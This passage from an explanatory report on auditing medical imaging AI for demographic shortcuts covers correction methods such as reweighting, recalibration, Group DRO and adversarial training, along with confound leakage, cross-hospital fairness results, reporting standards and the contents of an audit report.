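A model trained with these weights would estimate a risk of 75% for anyone with the shadow and 33% for anyone without it, whatever their age. Those are the true risks in the clinic where both age groups have the disease equally often. But at the original hospital, the AUC would fall from 0.86 to 0.70, and the model would estimate a risk of 33% for older people without the shadow, when their true risk is 67%. Reweighting therefore assumes that age will not be linked to disease where the hospital uses the model.

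It usually fails when the rare combinations contain too few people. Unequal weights make a dataset less informative, and its effective size is roughly

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective size for the table above is 640 people instead of 1,000. The skewed chest X-ray set, which tied sex to effusion, had 10,000 images but only 25 in each of the two rare combinations. Each of those 50 images would get a weight of 100, which would reduce the effective size to about 199, and a large network can memorize 50 images.

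Dropping patients from common groups, or sampling rare ones more often, works much like weighting. Balancing the ages in this way removed the detectable age shortcut from Brown and colleagues' effusion model. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites an experiment by Jackson, Yan and Malin in which oversampling cut a racial gap in missed disease by 74.7% with no material change in AUC. Synthetic data cut the same gap by only 10.6%. The review warns against ranking corrections across different studies.

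### Entering the attribute and recalibrating

When age is a legitimate predictor, its weight may still be wrong for the local patients. Developers can correct this without retraining the model, by replacing the prior odds from the training data with the hospital's own:

corrected odds = model's odds × (prior odds at the hospital / prior odds in the training data)

The invented model gives an older patient with the shadow a risk of 92%, or odds of 12. The prior odds for older people were 4 in the training data and are 1 in the clinic, so the corrected odds are 3 and the risk is 75%. The model gives a younger patient with the shadow a risk of 43%, or odds of 0.75. The prior odds for younger people were 1/4 in the training data and are also 1 in the clinic, so the corrected odds are again 3.

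This correction assumes that a finding means the same at both places. If the clinic sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease, the shadow will be fainter and the correction won't help. The correction also assumes that the model has fully used each patient's age. A network that can only estimate age from the image has applied only part of the factor of 4, so dividing by 4 would overcorrect. The most common problem is probably that the hospital doesn't know its own disease rates. If it takes them from diagnosis codes that miss half the young people with the disease, recalibration will carry that error into every score.

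Developers can also retrain the model with the attribute as an explicit input. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (2026) did this for a model that distinguishes heart failure caused by weak pumping from heart failure in which pumping strength is preserved. Adding demographics and existing illnesses, and training on altered copies of the images, raised the overall AUC to 0.76 and narrowed the gaps between groups. All the patients were inpatients with fluid in the lungs, so the result may not hold in an outpatient clinic.

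### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which a small group barely affects. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, minimizes the error of whichever group has the highest:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here *θ* stands for the network's internal numbers and *L_g* is the average error in group *g*, such as young people with the disease. During training, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of the groups with the largest errors.

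Group DRO is based on the assumption that a model does badly on a group because training gave that group too little weight. If the real cause is wrong labels or blurred films, group DRO will give more weight to cases from which the model can learn nothing. The model can also memorize a small group, or the gap between groups can narrow mainly because the model gets worse on the best-served group.

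*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that Group DRO gave steady but limited improvements, mostly on training sets of 800 images. On one artificial dataset, the uncorrected model misclassified nearly all the minority examples, while Group DRO got about half of them right. Group DRO usually beat a method that saves computation by retraining only the last layer. Two methods that use explanations of the model's decisions did better than Group DRO on average, but a shortcut based on age may be harder to explain than one based on an artificial marker.

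*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that good accuracy in the worst group doesn't prove that the network has stopped encoding the attribute. The auditor still has to repeat the tests for reliance on it.

### Removing the attribute from the representation

Adversarial training adjusts the network's shared layers so that a second output layer, the adversary, fails to predict age. A negative λ does the same in the shortcut test described earlier. The best-known version of adversarial training is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

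Removing all information about age can also remove the disease signal. In the invented data, 52% of older people have the shadow, compared with 28% of younger people, because more of the older people are sick. The shadow therefore helps predict age, so an adversary that penalizes every clue to age will penalize the shadow too. A conditional version, CDANN, makes age unpredictable only among people with the same label. Among sick people the shadow is equally common at any age, so the network can keep using it.

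Both versions assume that the model doesn't need the attribute, and they usually fail because the adversary is too weak. The network may encode age in a form that the adversary can't detect but a later layer can use. Experiments by Askari and Golnari suggest why this matters, although they erased age, sex and race with a linear formula instead of an adversary. Afterwards, a small neural network could predict age from one model's features with an AUC of 0.56, close to guessing, and from another's with an AUC of 0.69. The age gap in missed disease, described earlier, also narrowed more in the first model. This is consistent with the remaining age information keeping the gap open, but two models are too few to establish it.

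A correction can also narrow one gap between groups and widen another. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that performed worse in women. Balanced sampling alone left an AUC difference of 0.027 between the sexes, and adding adversarial training reduced it to 0.003. The combined correction also reduced the excess of false alarms among women, but sensitivity improved more in men, so the gap in sensitivity grew.

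### Subtracting a confounder from the inputs

With tabular data, researchers often try to remove the effect of age from the inputs before training. They fit a line that predicts each input from age, subtract the prediction, and train the model on what remains. Some of the effect can survive, because a straight line doesn't fully capture a curved relationship between an input and age, and several inputs together may reveal age even when none does alone.

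The subtraction can also add information about age that the inputs did not contain. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed how this happens. Suppose a laboratory reports a blood test in whole numbers, and the average is 5.3 in older patients and 4.9 in younger ones. Subtracting each group's average turns a result of 6 into 0.7 for an older patient and 1.1 for a younger one. Every older patient's value is now a whole number plus 0.7, and every younger patient's is a whole number plus 0.1. The averages are equal, as intended, but a decision tree with enough splits can identify the age group from the decimals. Logistic regression can't do this because it has only one weight for each input.

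Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in an extreme case by subtracting the label itself from the inputs. They used bank data to predict which customers would take out a term deposit. A small decision tree had an AUC of 0.75 before the subtraction and 0.98 after it. They then shuffled each input among the customers, which destroyed any real information about the label. The tree's AUC was now 0.48 without the subtraction and 0.99 with it, so the subtraction must have leaked the label into the inputs.

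Subtracting the label raised the accuracy of decision trees on eight of ten benchmark datasets, and of random forests and neural networks on seven. Weaker, simulated confounders caused apparent leakage in five of the ten. In a medical example, correcting for depression made speech seem to reveal attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder better than it does.

An auditor can run the same check by shuffling the inputs, applying the correction and training the model. Accuracy above chance indicates leakage, but accuracy at chance doesn't rule it out. In one simulation, leakage alone caused the correction to raise the share of variation explained from 29% to 42%. The ordinary shuffle didn't detect it, but shuffling only among people with the same value of the confounder did.

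*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a likely case of leakage in practice. A model predicted scores on the Trail Making Test, which measures attention and mental flexibility. Its accuracy rose slightly after the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education, and they concluded that information about these had leaked in. Removing noise could also produce a rise that small, so the shuffle test is worth running.

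### What happened at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) tests most of these methods. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks covered four outputs (no finding, effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined). For each pairing of output and attribute, they compared ordinary training with resampling, Group DRO, DANN, CDANN and a general method that averages the network's weights during training.

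They measured each fairness gap as a difference in error rates between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. The error rate was the share of cases missed for the three diseases, and the share of ill patients called healthy for "no finding". With ordinary training, the gaps reached 30 percentage points for age. Gaps were also larger in networks from which a probe could recover the attribute more easily.

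| Output | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but they don't prove that encoding caused the gaps. The networks also differed in their training settings, which could have affected both.

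The corrections worked on new patients from the same hospital. An ordinary network missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. Group DRO and DANN could close that gap at a similar AUC, while resampling helped only in some cases. However, the networks with the smallest gaps were less well calibrated. For "no finding", the correlation between the fairness gap and the difference in calibration error between groups was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. Some conflict is unavoidable when groups differ in how common a disease is. In the invented training data, the older group really is at higher risk, so scores that treat the two groups alike must be too low for the older group and too high for the younger one.

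The researchers then tested the Boston networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 pairings of output and attribute, the correlation was negative for five and positive but below 0.5 for three.

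A network trained in California classified ill men and ill women there as healthy about equally often. In Boston, this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a difference that an auditor could not have predicted from the California results.

The researchers also asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. They kept the networks whose AUC was close to that of the best ordinary network, then compared eight ways of choosing among them. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, output and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Among the training methods, DANN transferred best.

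This guidance is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values make it look. The p-value for DANN compared with ordinary training is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, probably because the researchers treated resampled averages as independent observations, as in the CheXzero study described earlier. The 42 settings also share networks and patients, so they are not independent either.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

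Kim and colleagues challenge the idea that encoding race makes a model unfair. In their nine pretrained networks, the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups averaged 0.069. In six of these networks, removing race from the features with a linear equation reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, because the classifier lost useful information, more for some groups than others. Kim and colleagues think the gap comes mostly from differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look, plus chance in the smaller groups.

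The Boston comparison used error rates at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues measured AUC in their removal experiments. The choice of measure may explain this disagreement as well as the earlier one with Askari and Golnari. Kim and colleagues found specificity gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 between age and racial groups, two or three times the gaps in AUC. In Askari and Golnari's experiments, the gaps had a different pattern in a second X-ray collection, which supports the finding that fairness has to be measured separately at each site.

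Large gaps remain to be corrected. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on Spanish X-rays. For 45 of 48 findings, the rate of missed disease differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. They also report a 100-point gap in detecting a breathing tube in the neck, but that finding appeared in only 163 images, so one of the age groups may have included very few of them.

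### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Blocking one shortcut may lead a network to use another, as Hill, Koback and Schilling showed in 2024. They used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a large American arthritis study, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They trained networks to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, which no knee X-ray should reveal. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the predictions were moderately accurate and that the heat maps meant to show which parts of the image the networks used were spurious.

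Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the predictions of beer drinking relied on confounders such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. Diet probably varied between clinics, and it may also vary with age and sex. The researchers tried to remove these influences, with only marginal success. Hill said that when they prevented a network from learning one such element, it learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

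The experiment is a severe test because there was no real signal for a network to use instead. A pneumonia model that can no longer use age can still use the lungs, but an auditor should expect some switching to other shortcuts wherever the disease signal is weak. After each correction, the auditor should therefore repeat the tests for every attribute, including those that looked harmless before. If accuracy on the original data barely falls after the developers block a strong shortcut, the network may have found another.

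### What standards and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting standard described earlier, recommends that researchers report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients, and describe what they did about fairness. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 companion, helps readers judge a study's quality. It has separate questions for building a model and for testing one, and both sets cover the participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, people who compile a dataset should document who is in it and who is missing, and people who use it should check performance in groups at risk of harm. A study could satisfy all three without testing whether its model relies on age.

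Existing illness gets less attention in such standards than age, sex and race. An exception is the 2026 guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, which recommends that authors discuss whether their results apply to patients with different comorbidities.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that recommends reporting results by age, sex, race and other relevant groups, and describing any plan for monitoring the device in use. FDA guidance is not legally binding. A manufacturer can get advance authorization for specified later changes, such as retraining, if it states how it will test them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither American authorization nor Europe's CE mark shows that a product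 is safe and unbiased for a particular group. Regulators also don't require manufacturers to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

The European Union's AI Act requires more, at least in its text. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs outside assessment. Developers of such systems must use data that are sufficiently representative of the intended patients, look for biases that could affect health, and monitor the product after sale. They must also state in the instructions, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. Under the 2024 law, these duties start to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a later date may now apply.

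### Missing results for commercial products

Before buying a commercial radiology product, a hospital can learn little from the literature about how well it works in different groups of patients. In a review published in *European Radiology* in June 2026, Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested 252 of these products. Of the 545 studies, 392 reported how many patients belonged to each group by age, sex or race, but only 77 (14% of all the studies) also reported how well the product worked in those groups.

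| Attribute | Studies reporting group sizes | Studies reporting group sizes and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 (excluding single-sex studies) | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-sponsored studies were detectably more likely to report results by group. The search ended in November 2024, and manufacturers may hold unpublished results. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance results by age, sex or ethnicity in the official Japanese documents for any of the approved products it examined.

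An overall figure can conceal a great deal. Suppose every case a model misses belongs to one group, which makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease. If the overall sensitivity is *S*, the sensitivity in that group is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, in studies where 47% of the patients were women. Its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These are mathematical limits and not estimates, and they use each group's share of all patients, which may differ from its share of the sick ones.

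Reporting by group also requires enough patients in each group. For tuberculosis software with a sensitivity of about 90%, Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 139 infected patients of each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the study must test about 2,800 people in total. Fourteen of the 21 datasets they examined were probably too small.

### What the audit report should contain

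The report should let a hospital decide whether to use the model and let a second auditor repeat the work. It needs at least the following.

1. The attributes the auditor tested and those left untested, with reasons. "Menopausal status: not recorded" warns the reader of a gap that silence would hide.
2. The AUC of the demographics-only and comorbidity baselines on the same patients, and how much the model adds to each.
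3. The number of patients with and without the disease in each group, with sensitivity, specificity and calibration at the hospital's threshold. Each figure needs an interval. A model that finds 18 of 20 sick young patients has a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%.
4. Every correction the developers tried, including those that failed, with results before and after it. The report should give results from the original hospital and from new ones separately.
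5. The reliance that remains, as the size of the change in scores or errors when the attribute changes. More than one test should support it. *SHORTKIT-ML* presents a framework that looks for shortcuts in a medical imaging network's features from several perspectives.
6. The changes that will trigger a new audit, the person responsible for watching for them, and the authority to switch the model off.

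Some triggers are events, such as a new scanner, a software update, a different referral rule or a change in how doctors code the disease. Others need a limit set in advance, such as how far the age mix of patients or the disease rate in any age group can move from its value in the audit.

Missed cases are a poor trigger because they are slow and expensive to count. In the screening example from the previous section, the model with the shortcut misses half of the premenopausal women who have the disease, but only about 1% of the premenopausal women it does not flag have it. Without the shortcut, the figure would be about 0.5%. Giving a definitive test to 1,000 of these unflagged women would find about 10 cases with the shortcut and 5 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

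Measuring the share of women flagged requires no extra tests. Without the shortcut, the model flags 11.4% of women both before and after menopause. With it, the model flags 3.9% before menopause and 26.3% after. A hospital could notice such a change within a few hundred patients. The cause might be a real change in who has the disease, so staff should investigate before anyone adjusts the threshold.
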